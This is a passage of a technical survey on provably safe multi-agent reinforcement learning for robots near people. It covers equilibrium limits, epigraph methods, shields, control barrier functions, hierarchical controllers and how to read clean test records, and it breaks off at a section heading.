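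Li and Azizan prove that the task policies converge to a generalised Nash equilibrium, in which no robot can improve the team's result by changing its own policy without breaking the shared safety constraint. The equilibrium is called "generalised" because this constraint makes the policies available to each robot depend on what the others do.

### Why the equilibrium may be a poor one

Suppose two robots are carrying a long load towards a worker. If both keep going, the load comes 0.5 metres too close. If only one brakes, the load swings round and comes 1 metre too close. If both brake, they stop with 0.2 metres to spare. When the safety policies start with both robots going, neither robot can keep the load farther from the worker by changing its own policy alone, so the method never reaches the safe policies, in which both brake.

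The set it finds may therefore be smaller than the largest possible one, and it can vary with the starting policies and the order of updates. A team that starts inside the set never enters the missed state. But if the robots are ever in that state, they follow their safety policies and come too close to the worker, even though they could have stopped in time.

As with CA-CMPG, the task policies can get stuck where no robot gains by changing its policy alone. Li and Azizan distinguish this "person-by-person" optimality from the best team outcome. Reaching the best team outcome typically requires extra mathematical structure, such as convexity, or a search over joint actions.

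### The continuous-time version

These methods divide time into fixed steps, so they are less suited to machines that must react at irregular intervals. *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the epigraph form to continuous time. The main motive is that state constraints make the ordinary value function jump, and neural networks approximate jumps badly. The epigraph value V(x, z) has no such jumps, and the smallest z with V(x, z) ≤ 0 equals the lowest discounted task cost possible without a violation.

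The allowance now changes at the rate

dz/dt = −l − z ln γ.

The first term reduces the allowance. The second term is positive when z is positive, because ln γ is negative, so the remaining allowance grows like money earning interest. This growth compensates for discounting, which gives later task costs less weight.

Wang and colleagues give a proof that V is the unique viscosity solution of a Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, which relates V to its rates of change. A viscosity solution may have kinks where ordinary derivatives do not exist. One step of the derivation is approximate because it discounts future violations, while the definition of V discounts only task costs. The extra discounting shrinks a late violation without changing its sign, so it should not affect which states count as safe.

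Def-MARL draws z at random in training and searches for it in operation, while the new algorithm computes z from the critics during training. The finished actors do not need z, so they avoid a search at every step. But if the critics predict a violation, no z meets the condition, and the algorithm can only keep z within a preset range. The theory lets every policy use the full state, but the trained actors use local observations. For those actors, the researchers measured violation rates but did not prove a limit on them.

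### What a trained network inherits

The epigraph proofs assume the optimal policy for each z and exact values. Zhang and colleagues state that safety is no longer guaranteed when training only approximately minimises its objective. The theory also leaves out noise, disturbances and communication delays. As a precaution, robots using Def-MARL choose a z at which the predicted violation is well below zero. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026), which applies the epigraph form to connected vehicles, notes that the exact best z is difficult to find in practice.

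Wang and colleagues prove a bound for a related update rule in continuous time. If each update has an error of at most ε, the long-run error in the value is at most ε/(1 − γ^Δt), where Δt is the length of a time step. With γ = 0.99 per second and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.1 for one-second steps, which is enough to erase the moderate policy's margin in the first table. The bound rises to about 2 for steps of 0.05 seconds, unless the error per update also shrinks.

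Li and Azizan prove their results for finite sets of states and actions, and say that their practical algorithm, MADAC, does not in general inherit the strict guarantees. The safety value, as they define it, is especially sensitive to error. Over an endless run, discounting shrinks later margins towards zero, so all safe states have a value of exactly zero and all unsafe states have a negative value. To detect the collision at step 500, a network would have to distinguish −0.0065 from 0. They mention a common alternative formula with an added term that can give safe states positive values.

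MADAC also enforces its constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, which it updates using the average estimated safety value over sampled states. If those estimates were exact, none would be above zero, so this multiplier too could only rise. With inexact estimates, values that are too high in some states can offset negative values in others when they are averaged.

Researchers find errors of this kind when they check learned sets directly. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) tested learned safe sets for robot arms on 100,000 states near the boundary, where failures are most likely. In almost 1 per cent of these states, the solver found no action that would keep the arm in the set. The guarantee of staying safe for ever no longer holds from such a state, though a collision does not necessarily follow.

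### When nobody controls the person

If the model treats a worker as one more controlled agent, a state counts as safe when *some* combination of robot and worker actions avoids contact, but the worker may not know which action to take. The safe states should instead form a set in which the robots always have an action that keeps the system in the set, whatever the worker does. This is called a robust controlled invariant set. *SHARP* (2021) uses this definition, with a limit on what the human can do.

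The stronger condition shrinks the set. If a worker is 1 metre away and certain to stand still, a robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared can travel at up to 2 metres per second and still stop before contact. If the worker may approach at 1.6 metres per second, the robot's limit drops to about 0.96 metres per second, even with instant reactions. If the rule also forbids contact after the robot has stopped, the set may be empty, because a worker can walk up to a parked robot that has nowhere to go.

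Li and Azizan extend their method to random dynamics by using the worst next state that has any chance of occurring. A training partner who steps out once in a million time steps therefore restricts the robots as much as one who does so constantly. But if the partner never steps out during training, the resulting set offers no protection against a worker who does.

Some proofs require the person to help. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (2021) proves that an invariant set exists if the human has backup actions and behaves as the proof assumes. Proofs that rely on bounds on movement assume less about the person, but *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (2017) warns that such bounds tend to make predictions too conservative, and that the guarantee fails if real movements exceed them. The robot travelling at 0.96 metres per second needs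 0.48 seconds to stop. A worker running towards it at 3 metres per second would cover 1.44 metres in that time and reach the robot while it was still moving.

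## Proofs for filters that override unsafe actions

A runtime filter checks each action a robot's policy proposes and replaces any that would break a safety condition, so its guarantee does not depend on how well the policy's neural network has learned. Garg and colleagues compare four approaches to multi-robot safety, and filtering is the only one they credit with guarantees in practice as well as in theory. However, filtering requires known dynamics. Engineers can measure how a robot brakes and turns, but they have no equation for how a worker moves, so the proofs are harder to apply when people are present.

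### Solving a safety game in advance

A shield is a runtime filter that a program computes from a formal model and a logical rule. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, extended shields from single agents to teams. Their method has four steps:

1. Designers write a coarse model of the environment with finitely many states. For two robots in a corridor of six cells, the model needs only the distance between the robots and the way each pair of moves changes it.
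2. They write the safety rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time. A simple rule is □¬unsafe, which means that the system never enters an unsafe state.
3. A program turns the model and the rule into a game. The environment chooses what the robots observe next, the robots choose a joint action, and the robots lose if they ever break the rule. The program deletes every state from which the environment can force a loss. The remaining states form the winning region.
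4. In operation, the shield accepts a joint action if it keeps the game in the winning region. Otherwise it substitutes a safe joint action that changes as few robots' actions as possible.

If the two robots are in adjacent cells and the right-hand one tries to move left while the other stays, the shield makes both stay. It also penalizes the right-hand robot so that it learns to stop proposing the move. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer et al., 2024) calls this kind of override post-shielding. In pre-shielding, the shield removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses.

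The safety proof is that the game starts in the winning region and every action the shield accepts keeps it there. This holds for any policy, including an untrained one, so the guarantee covers exploration as well as operation.

But the proof covers only movements that the model allows. Suppose the game treats a worker as part of the environment and lets them move one cell per step, with cells half a metre wide and steps a quarter of a second long. A worker who walks at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.4 metres per step, which fits the model. One who runs at 3 metres per second covers 0.75 metres and can end up two cells away, which the model does not allow, so the proof no longer applies.

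Even with a correct model, the winning region may be empty. For example, suppose a robot is in a dead-end aisle and must never share a cell with a worker. When the robot is at the closed end and the worker is in the next cell, no action is safe, so the program deletes that state. It then deletes the state with one free cell between them, because the worker can close the gap, and it continues until no states remain. A side bay that the robot can always reach before the worker would restore the winning region. Solving the game in advance lets designers find this out before they build anything.

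### One shield or many

A central shield needs the state and proposed action of every agent at every step, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent has five actions, two agents have 25 joint actions and ten have almost 10 million. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute central shields for more than two agents on their grid maps.

They therefore also propose factored shields, each of which covers one block of the floor, such as three cells by three. To cross a border, a robot needs permission from one shield to leave and from the next to join. If either shield blocks the crossing, the robot takes a default action, such as staying where it is. The computation depends on how many robots a block can hold rather than on fleet size. The proof requires the default action to be safe whenever a shield blocks a crossing, so the model has to include braking,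 because a robot moving at 2 metres per second cannot simply stay in its cell.

Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that factored shields reject some safe moves because neighbouring shields do not share information, so robots get stuck at the borders between shields. Dynamic shields reduce this problem by splitting, merging and recomputing as the robots move.

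Decentralised shields need no communication while the robots are running. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) describes an algorithm that computes a central shield and then splits it into one shield per robot. For each situation, the algorithm starts from one joint action known to be safe, then tries adding actions to each robot's list of permitted actions. It keeps an addition only if every combination of listed actions is safe and each robot can still work out the shield's next state for itself. This method assumes that all the robots observe the same information. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) covers the case where they do not.

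A robot with a partial view can also use its memory. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) give each robot a shield that tracks every situation consistent with what the robot has observed. The shield permits only actions that are safe in all of those situations. In one example, two robots with no sensors reach their targets safely because their shields make them follow a fixed sequence of moves.

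Sometimes no action is safe in every possible situation, and the shield then reports a failure. Yang and Yoshida tested three robots that chose at random among permitted actions on a crowded four-by-four grid. The shields failed in 41.4 per cent of runs when the robots could see one cell in each direction, and in 2.2 per cent when they could see two. A more cautious shield never failed, but all three robots reached their targets in less than 1 per cent of runs. The construction also permits a joint action if it *can* lead to a safe state, so designers must check the worst case separately when an action has several possible outcomes. Yang and Yoshida do this with a program called PRISM.

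### Contracts between robots

Giving each agent an independent list of safe actions rules out some useful teamwork. Suppose two robots at a crossing can each enter or wait, and the only unsafe outcome is both entering. A central shield allows the other three combinations. Without communication, at most one robot's list can contain "enter". If each list must be safe whatever the other robot does, neither robot may ever enter.

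*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) solves this with contracts. A contract gives each robot an obligation that the other robots can rely on, such as "robot 2 always waits". Before training, a program searches many candidate contracts and certifies those that pass two tests. First, the obligations together must imply the team's safety rule. Second, there must be a winning region in which every robot always has at least one permitted action and every combination of permitted actions keeps the team in the region.

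Reasoning in which two robots rely on each other could easily be circular. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid this by ordering the agents so that each relies only on those before it. Adalat and colleagues allow mutual reliance, which is sound because the program checks all the obligations at once.

Their first theorem states that the team never breaks the rule if every robot keeps to its permitted actions. A second states that the best safe policy remains available if at least one certified contract permits it. During training, a selection algorithm tries different certified contracts and favours those that earn more reward, but it may switch only between episodes. In the largest test environments, the search covered up to 12,001 candidate contracts and certified up to 390.

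The contracts replace communication, but the program still needs a joint model. It analyses the state of the whole team together with a record of each obligation, so the computation can grow exponentially with the number of robots. Each robot must also be able to work out its permitted actions from its own observations and the name of the current contract.

| Shield | Communication in operation | Growth of computation | What the proof covers |
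|---|---|---|---|
| Central | every robot's state and proposed action | exponential in the size of the team | the team never breaks the rule |
| Factored | robots with local shields; shields with their neighbours at borders | exponential in the number of robots per block | the same, though shields may refuse safe moves |
| Decentralised | none | requires a central shield first | every combination of permitted actions is safe |
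| Contract-based | only the choice of contract, between episodes | joint model for every candidate contract | the team never breaks the rule if all agents keep to their permitted actions |

### Barrier functions

Shields suit problems with a manageable number of states. For continuous motion, engineers more often use a control barrier function (CBF), a function h of the state that is non-negative where the system is safe. If a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person, a natural choice is h = distance − 0.5. The filter then enforces

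ḣ ≥ −αh,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it. In the limiting case ḣ = −αh, the margin after t seconds is h(0)e^(−αt), which approaches zero but never reaches it. A system that starts safe and always satisfies the condition therefore stays safe.

At every control step, the filter finds the action u closest to the action that the policy wanted:

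minimise ‖u − u_wanted‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x).

For many robots, ḣ depends linearly on the action, which makes this a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. Suppose a person stands still 1.2 metres ahead, and the policy outputs a velocity of 1.2 metres per second forwards and 0.5 sideways. The margin is 0.7 metres and α is 1 per second, so the filter cuts the forward speed to 0.7 metres per second and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

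### A person two metres away

If the person is 2.0 metres away, the margin is 1.5 metres, so the robot and person may approach each other at no more than 1.5 metres per second. A person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second exceeds that limit alone, so the robot must retreat at 0.1 metres per second. If the person is 1.0 metre away, the robot must retreat at 1.1 metres per second.

| Distance | Margin h | Total closing speed allowed | Robot's fastest permitted motion if the person approaches at 1.6 m/s |
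|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 2.5 m | 2.5 m/s | 0.9 m/s towards the person |
| 2.1 m | 1.6 m | 1.6 m/s | stationary |
| 2.0 m | 1.5 m | 1.5 m/s | 0.1 m/s away |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s | 1.1 m/s away |
| 0.5 m | 0 m | 0 m/s | 1.6 m/s away |

If the robot cannot reverse at the required speed, the quadratic program has no solution and the robot has no safe action. A robot that cannot reverse at all has no safe action once the person is closer than 2.1 metres. A robot that can reverse fast enough also needs room behind it. If the person keeps walking for 5 seconds from a distance of 2.0 metres, the robot must back up by about 6.5 metres.

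A larger α only postpones the problem. With α = 2, the robot is allowed to drive towards the approaching person at 1.4 metres per second when they are 2.0 metres apart, and at 1.0 metre it needs to retreat at only 0.6 metres per second. But at 0.5 metres it must retreat at 1.6 metres per second whatever α is, and it has less time to build up that speed than with a smaller α.

The example also assumes that the filter can set the robot's speed instantly. Real robots control acceleration, which affects the distance only through the speed. *HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) uses higher-order barrier functions for this case. It applies the barrier condition a second time, to ḣ + αh, and its proof requires both h and ḣ + αh to be non-negative at the start. If the robot is driving at 1.0 metre per second towards the approaching person when the sensors first detect them at 2.0 metres,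 the closing speed is 2.6 metres per second and ḣ + αh is −1.1, so the theorem does not cover that starting state.

Sensor errors make the filter more restrictive. If the measured distance of 2.0 metres can be wrong by 0.1 metres and is 0.2 seconds old, the person may have walked 0.32 metres closer since. Allowing for both leaves a margin of 1.08 metres, so the robot must retreat at 0.52 metres per second instead of 0.1. Errors in the model of the robot have a similar effect, for example if a wet floor halves its braking power.

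The 1.6 metres per second is also an assumption. If a person 2.0 metres away ran at 3 metres per second, the robot would have to retreat at 1.5 metres per second.

### Making sure that a safe action exists

The safety theorem of Ahmad and colleagues states that robots that start safe stay safe if they satisfy the barrier conditions at every step. It does not prove that the robots can always satisfy those conditions. The method's reward includes a penalty for violated constraints, which would be unnecessary if the optimization program always had a solution.

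A filter is less likely to find a safe action when more people are present. If two workers walk towards a robot from opposite ends of an aisle and are both 1.0 metre away, the robot must retreat from each of them at 1.1 metres per second, which is impossible however powerful its engine is.

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, guarantee that the filter for a single robot can always find a permitted action, by keeping a fallback available. At each step, the filter simulates a backup policy for a fixed time ahead. The simulated robot must stay safe and finish in a small set of states where a simple controller can provably keep it safe forever. The filter then permits only actions that preserve this fallback. The backup policy's own action always preserves it and stays within the motors' limits, so at least one action is always permitted.

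The backup policy can be a neural network that nobody has verified in advance, because the filter relies only on a simulation of what the policy will do from the current state. But the proof assumes that the dynamics are known and deterministic, so the guarantee holds only if the simulation correctly predicts the motion of everything in the environment.

For a warehouse robot, the obvious fallback is to brake and stand still. That is safe among racks, but it cannot keep an approaching person 0.5 metres away. The designers can change the rule so that the robot must be stationary before the gap closes to 0.5 metres. If the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared and the person approaches at up to 1.6 metres per second, the robot's speed v towards the person must satisfy

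v²/4 + 0.8v ≤ distance − 0.5.

The first term is the robot's braking distance, and the second is how far the person walks while it brakes. The robot may drive towards the person at 1.33 metres per second when they are 2.0 metres apart and at 0.54 when they are 1.0 metre apart, whereas the original rule made it retreat in both cases. With a reaction delay of 0.3 seconds, the limit at 2.0 metres drops to 0.79 metres per second. Braking always preserves the condition, so a safe action always exists, even with a worker at each end of the aisle. The new rule protects people from a moving robot, but they can still walk into a stationary one.

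### Learning above the safety layer

A filter prevents unsafe actions, but it does not help a team make progress. Two robots that meet head-on in an aisle can both stay stopped forever without breaking any rule. Hierarchical methods therefore train a high-level policy to coordinate the team and leave moment-to-moment safety to a lower layer.

In Ahmad and colleagues' method, the high-level policy chooses a skill for each vehicle, a short manoeuvre that ends when the vehicle reaches a target state or runs out of time. A second network sets the parameters of the quadratic program that carries out the skill, including how quickly the safety margin may shrink. Training adjusts this network by calculating how the program's solution changes with those parameters. The barrier theorem allows any positive rate of shrinkage, so the learned parameters do not invalidate it. But they can make the program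 more likely to have no solution, because a vehicle that brakes later may need more braking power than it has.

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, use a lower layer that does not solve a program at every step. They introduce a slack variable that equals the remaining safety margin, which turns each safety inequality into an equation. The combinations of state and slack that satisfy the equations form a surface, the constraint manifold. The controller's output is the sum of three terms:

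- The first cancels any motion that would take the system off the surface, including motion caused by neighbours.
- The second pulls the system back if numerical errors have moved it off.
- The third is the part of the desired action that runs along the surface.

The slack variable can shrink only at a rate that falls to zero as the slack does, so the margin never runs out. Barrier functions use the same idea, but this controller can compute the action directly from a formula. Guo and colleagues estimate that full training takes about 9 hours with this controller and 137 hours with a filter that solves quadratic programs.

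The lower layer has no learned parts, so a given set of subgoals always has the same effect. This makes the high-level policy easier to train, but it removes only one source of nonstationarity, because each robot's teammates still change which subgoals they choose as they learn.

Under the theorem, the whole team stays safe for all time if every robot starts on its own manifold. The theorem assumes that each robot controls only its own motion, observes the position and velocity of every neighbour, and never has more constraints at their limit at once than it has independent controls. For a robot on a flat floor, the maximum is two, so the theorem does not cover one squeezed between a rack, another robot and a worker. The single-robot theorem it builds on also requires that a suitable action exists within the motor limits, but the listed assumptions for teams omit this condition.

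The reported safety rates of both hierarchical methods are close to 100 per cent in simulation. Guo and colleagues attribute their violations, in fewer than 2 per cent of cases, to finite time steps, estimation errors, too many simultaneous constraints and a limit on the number of neighbours. In their experiments, each robot considers only the three nearest robots or obstacles, so it gives no protection to a worker who is fourth nearest, even if the worker is moving faster than the other three.

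### Who has to give way

When two robots approach each other, designers can divide the duty to avoid a collision. With a gap of 2.0 metres and α = 1, the permitted closing speed is 1.5 metres per second, so they could let each robot contribute 0.75. If one of the two is instead a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, a robot that still drives forwards at 0.75 brings the closing speed to 2.35, which exceeds the limit. The robot has to take on the whole duty and retreat at 0.1 metres per second.

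Guo and colleagues use braking distances to divide responsibility for avoiding collisions. Each robot keeps a margin that includes v²/(2a), where v is the closing speed and a is the available deceleration. Between two robots, a is twice one robot's braking limit because both are expected to brake, while for an obstacle it is just one robot's limit. For example, a robot that can brake at 2 metres per second squared and drives at 1.4 metres per second towards a person walking at 1.6 metres per second has a closing speed of 3.0 metres per second.

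| How the robot classifies the person | Braking margin |
|---|---|
| As another robot | 3.0² / (2 × 4) = 1.125 m |
| As an obstacle | 3.0² / (2 × 2) = 2.25 m |

The robot needs 0.7 seconds to stop. In that time it travels 0.49 metres and a person who does not slow down walks 1.12 metres, so the gap between them shrinks by 1.61 metres. The first margin is almost half a metre too small. The second is enough for the robot to stop and then reverse until it matches the person's speed.

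Classifying people as obstacles is therefore the better choice, but the theorem requires a moving obstacle to have a known trajectory. Also, because the margin depends on the closing speed, its rate of change depends on the accelerations of both parties, and robots are assumed to observe only positions and velocities. This problem arises between robots too, but they could transmit their accelerations to one another, which a worker cannot do.

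Contracts raise a similar issue. At the crossing, a contract in which "the worker always waits" would let the robot enter at any time. A program can certify that contract, but the theorem applies only while every agent keeps to its permitted actions, and no shield restricts the worker's actions. Designers could physically make the worker wait, for example with a gate that stays locked while a robot is in the crossing. Without such a device, the robot's permitted actions must be safe for anything the worker might do. Contracts were meant to replace this cautious rule, although robots can still use them among themselves.

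Taking on the whole duty can also affect robots far from the person. Suppose robot A must retreat from a worker at 1.1 metres per second, and robot B is parked 0.8 metres behind it. If the robots must also stay 0.5 metres apart, their margin is 0.3 metres. With that margin, A may close in on B at no more than 0.3 metres per second, so B has to back away at 0.8 metres per second or faster, even if it cannot see the worker. If B does not move, A has no safe action. A filter that works for one robot and one person may therefore fail in a queue of robots unless they communicate or leave one another room to retreat.

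### Bounding or predicting human motion

A filter that assumes a maximum human speed gives a stronger guarantee than one that predicts how people will move, because its guarantee also covers workers who are distracted, curious or hostile. However, it makes robots stop much more often.

Suppose a robot's path takes it past a worker standing at a shelf, with 1.5 metres between them at the closest point. The original 0.5-metre rule leaves a margin of 1.0 metre there. If the filter assumes that the worker could step towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second at any moment, the robot would have to be moving away at 0.6 metres per second at that point, so it cannot drive straight past. If the filter predicts that the worker will stay at the shelf, the robot can pass at full speed, because at the closest point it is moving neither towards the worker nor away.

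A filter that wrongly predicts a person's movement can allow a collision. Suppose it predicts that a worker 2.0 metres ahead will stand still, so it lets the robot approach at 1.5 metres per second, but the worker steps towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second. If the robot needs 0.3 seconds to react, the gap shrinks to 1.07 metres before the robot starts to brake at 2 metres per second squared. They collide about 0.4 seconds later, with the robot still moving at 0.7 metres per second.

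Designers can replace the single prediction with a region that contains the person's actual movement with high probability. If the region is correct in 99.9 per cent of encounters, and a robot has 100 independent encounters per shift, about one shift in ten will include a movement outside the region. Most of these movements will not lead to contact. The barrier proof does not establish how often people move outside the region, so that figure has to come from data on how people move around these particular robots.

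The choice of safety rule can make worst-case assumptions less restrictive. If the robot must be stationary before the gap closes to 0.5 metres, it could pass the worker at the shelf at about 0.96 metres per second without any prediction, assuming it reacts instantly. Designers can also keep the speed bound in the filter and confine predictions to the high-level policy, which could use them to choose an emptier aisle. A wrong prediction would then delay the team, but the safety guarantee would still depend only on the bound, the sensors and the brakes.

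## Tests in simulation and on robots without people

The proofs for constrained training and runtime filters assume conditions that real systems only approximate, such as exact value estimates or instant control. Tests can show how much these approximations matter. The tests below involve no people, and most use three or four simulated agents. Some methods were much safer than their proofs guarantee, but others became unsafe in up to a few percent of runs even though their proofs rule out any violation.

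### How much a clean record shows

Suppose a team completes 1,000 independent episodes without a collision. If the probability of a collision is p per episode, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.003. At 95 per cent confidence, the test therefore rules out only collision rates above about 0.3 per cent. If an episode represents one shift and a warehouse runs three shifts a day, a rate of 0.3 per cent means about three collisions a year.

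After n clean episodes, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Clean episodes | Highest collision rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 96 | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% |

The episodes must also resemble later operation and be independent. If a deterministic robot starts from the same position 1,000 times in a deterministic simulator, all the runs are identical and provide only as much evidence as one episode.

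Results can also vary a lot between training runs, so researchers usually train several teams from different random seeds. If three teams each complete 32 episodes without a collision, all 96 episodes are evidence about the training method. But the team that goes into the warehouse has completed only 32 of them, so its collision rate could still be as high as about 9 per cent.

### MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian on divided robot bodies

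When Gu and colleagues introduced MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian in 2021, no public benchmark for safe multi-agent learning existed, so they built two. In Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, several agents share control of one robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo. For example, two agents may each control three joints of HalfCheetah, a running robot. Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite divides the joints of robot arms among agents in the same way.

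In the Ant tasks, a legged robot walks down a corridor and incurs a cost of 1 at each step when it is within 1.8 metres of a wall or has toppled over. HalfCheetah incurs a cost whenever it is less than 9 metres from a moving obstacle. In the Robosuite task for which the paper gives results, two arms must fit a peg into a hole while keeping it out of a forbidden area.

The comparison covered five methods, with five seeds each. Three of them, MAPPO, HAPPO and IPPO (in which each agent learns by PPO on its own), have no constraints and went far over the cost budgets. The other two, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, brought the average cost down to zero across nine MuJoCo set-ups and almost to zero on the peg task. Safety reduced reward somewhat, since neither method got more reward than HAPPO on any task. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally got more reward than MACPO, and on the Ant tasks it also got more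 than MAPPO.

MACPO's theorem cannot explain how well the algorithm did here, because it covers neither the practical version nor the over-budget policies from which training started. Starting over budget also meant that the experiments could not test the theorem's main guarantee, that every policy tried during training is within budget.

The MAPPO-Lagrangian results are less clear about the effect of adjusting the penalty during training. The paper lists a step size of 0.001 for the multiplier, but Zhang and colleagues found 10⁻⁷ in the official code. If the published runs used the code's setting, the multiplier barely moved from its starting value of 0.78, and the results mostly show the effect of a fixed penalty.

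The results are plots of average cost, so a single bad run may not be visible. HalfCheetah had a cost budget of 5, and the settings list 32 evaluation episodes of 1,000 steps each. Without discounting, the robot could spend 160 steps too close to the obstacle in one episode and still be within budget on average, if the other 31 episodes had no cost.

The benchmark also differs from a warehouse because its agents are parts of one body, so they cannot drive into each other, and one agent's mistake immediately affects the others through their shared joints. Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, used a wider range of six domains, including teams of exploring rovers and two of these walking robots. Their method rewards agents for reaching unfamiliar observations and can use costs for the whole team. It reduced unsafe behaviour by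 50 per cent at best, and a halved rate can still be high.

### Def-MARL in simulation and in flight

Def-MARL, which uses the epigraph form in training, is meant to prevent violations at every step. Zhang and colleagues tested it on eight simulated tasks. In six of them, three agents move among three fixed obstacles, for example to cover a set of goals or get through a corridor. In the other two, HalfCheetah robots run behind a moving wall that they must not hit. The researchers trained every method with three seeds and tested the trained teams from 32 starting conditions.

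The baselines were MAPPO-Lagrangian and a method with a fixed penalty, each tested with several settings. With a low penalty or a low starting multiplier, teams often broke the safety rules. With high values, they were about as safe as Def-MARL but performed the task much worse. In the corridor task, the lightly penalised teams left one agent behind, and the heavily penalised ones stopped pursuing the goals. Def-MARL had a high safety rate and performed the tasks well using the same settings in every task.

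On the six tasks with three agents, its safety rates were between 97.9 and 99.0 per cent. This is the share of *agents* that stayed safe for a whole run, so the share of safe runs may be lower. At 97.9 per cent, six of the 288 agent-runs (three seeds, 32 starts and three agents) were unsafe. Those six came from between two and six of the 96 runs, so between 2 and 6 per cent of runs included a violation.

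The difference between counting safe agents and counting safe runs matters more in large teams. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with eight agents and tested it with up to 512 at the same density. With 512 agents, 99.5 per cent stayed safe, a higher share than in the result for three, but two or three agents still became unsafe in an average run. If violations were independent, only about 8 per cent of runs would have none. A worker who walks among all 512 robots would care about that figure, while one who only ever meets three would care more about the rate per agent.

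One experiment shows how much the critics' errors matter. When the robots chose z exactly as the theory prescribes, with no extra margin, 93.4 per cent of agents stayed safe in a task where they form a line. Requiring a predicted margin made them safer:

| Required margin | Agents that stayed safe | Task cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4% | 0.102 |
| 0.2 | 96.5% | 0.108 |
| 0.4 | 98.6% | 0.117 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.127 |

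Avoiding every violation in this test raised the task cost by about a quarter. The margin of 0.5 is an engineering choice that the researchers checked by experiment, and the proof does not determine how large it should be. With no violations in 96 runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as 3.1 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues also flew the trained policies on small quadcopters called Crazyflies. They compared Def-MARL with model predictive control, a standard method that uses a model of the drones to plan a short way ahead at every step. In the first task, three drones had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover three goals. Def-MARL succeeded from all 16 starting conditions. A central planner never succeeded until the researchers told it which drone should go to which goal. With goals assigned, the central planner succeeded in 87.5 per cent of flights, and separate planners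 on each drone succeeded in 62.5 per cent. With seven drones in the same space, Def-MARL succeeded in all nine flights.

In the second task, two drones had to keep a third in view while staying out of a zone around it. Def-MARL and the central planner were safe in all 16 flights, but the separate planners were safe in only seven. A flight counted as unsafe if drones entered a safety radius larger than the drones themselves, but no drones collided.

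Sixteen flights are enough to compare two methods but not to establish a low failure rate. If Def-MARL and the separate planners were equally safe, the chance that all nine unsafe flights would be the planners' is about 4 in 10,000. But after 16 safe flights, Def-MARL's unsafe rate could still be as high as 17 per cent. The flights are still valuable because real drones are subject to sensor noise, air currents and delays, which the proof does not cover.

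### Constraint-manifold control in six environments

The safety layer in Guo and colleagues' controller has no learned parts, so inexact critics cannot make the controller unsafe. They tested it in six simulated environments with three agents each. Four were two-dimensional and had three obstacles. The other two, which included a detailed model of the Crazyflie, had drones flying in three dimensions and six obstacles.

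They also tested two simpler versions. One drives each agent straight towards its goal with no safety layer. The other adds the safety layer but not the learned policy that chooses subgoals. The first three columns of figures give the share of agents that became unsafe during a run, and the last gives the share that stayed safe and reached their goals.

| Environment | Unsafe: no safety layer | Unsafe: safety layer only | Unsafe: full method | Success: full method |
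|---|---|---|---|---|
| LidarSpread | 67.8% | 2.4% | 0.2% | 87.3% |
| LidarTarget | 37.6% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 71.9% |
| LidarLine | 66.7% | 3.1% | 0.3% | 85.8% |
| LidarBicycle | 39.0% | 2.8% | 1.4% | 64.7% |
| LinearDrone | 25.6% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 93.7% |
| CrazyFlie | 25.8% | 1.4% | 0.1% | 99.2% |

The safety layer prevents most of the violations, but the learned policy also reduces them. The theorem guarantees safety whatever subgoals the agents receive, so the learned policy should not affect safety. In LidarSpread, however, adding the learned policy cut the share of unsafe agents by a factor of about 14, probably because a well-coordinated team seldom gets into the crowded situations where the theorem's assumptions fail. The low violation rates therefore depend partly on a neural network, and they might rise if a person's behaviour pushed the team into situations it had learned to avoid.

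Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to finite time steps, estimation errors, too many simultaneous constraints and the limit of three neighbours. The neighbour limit can cause violations even when the three are the nearest ones, because a neighbour may already be too close when it enters an agent's list. All four causes would also occur in a warehouse, but the researchers do not say how many violations each one accounts for. An engineer would want to know, because a faster computer could shorten the time steps but would not help a robot caught between two racks and a worker.

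Guo and colleagues tested the method in simulation by increasing the number of agents or obstacles to 21 on a map of the same size, without retraining. Its safety rates stayed near 100 per cent, while those of the learned baselines fell sharply. However, in LidarBicycle, where agents steer like bicycles, more than a third of agents failed to reach their goals safely. Almost all of these stayed safe but never arrived.

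### SafeDiSTL: dividing a shared violation

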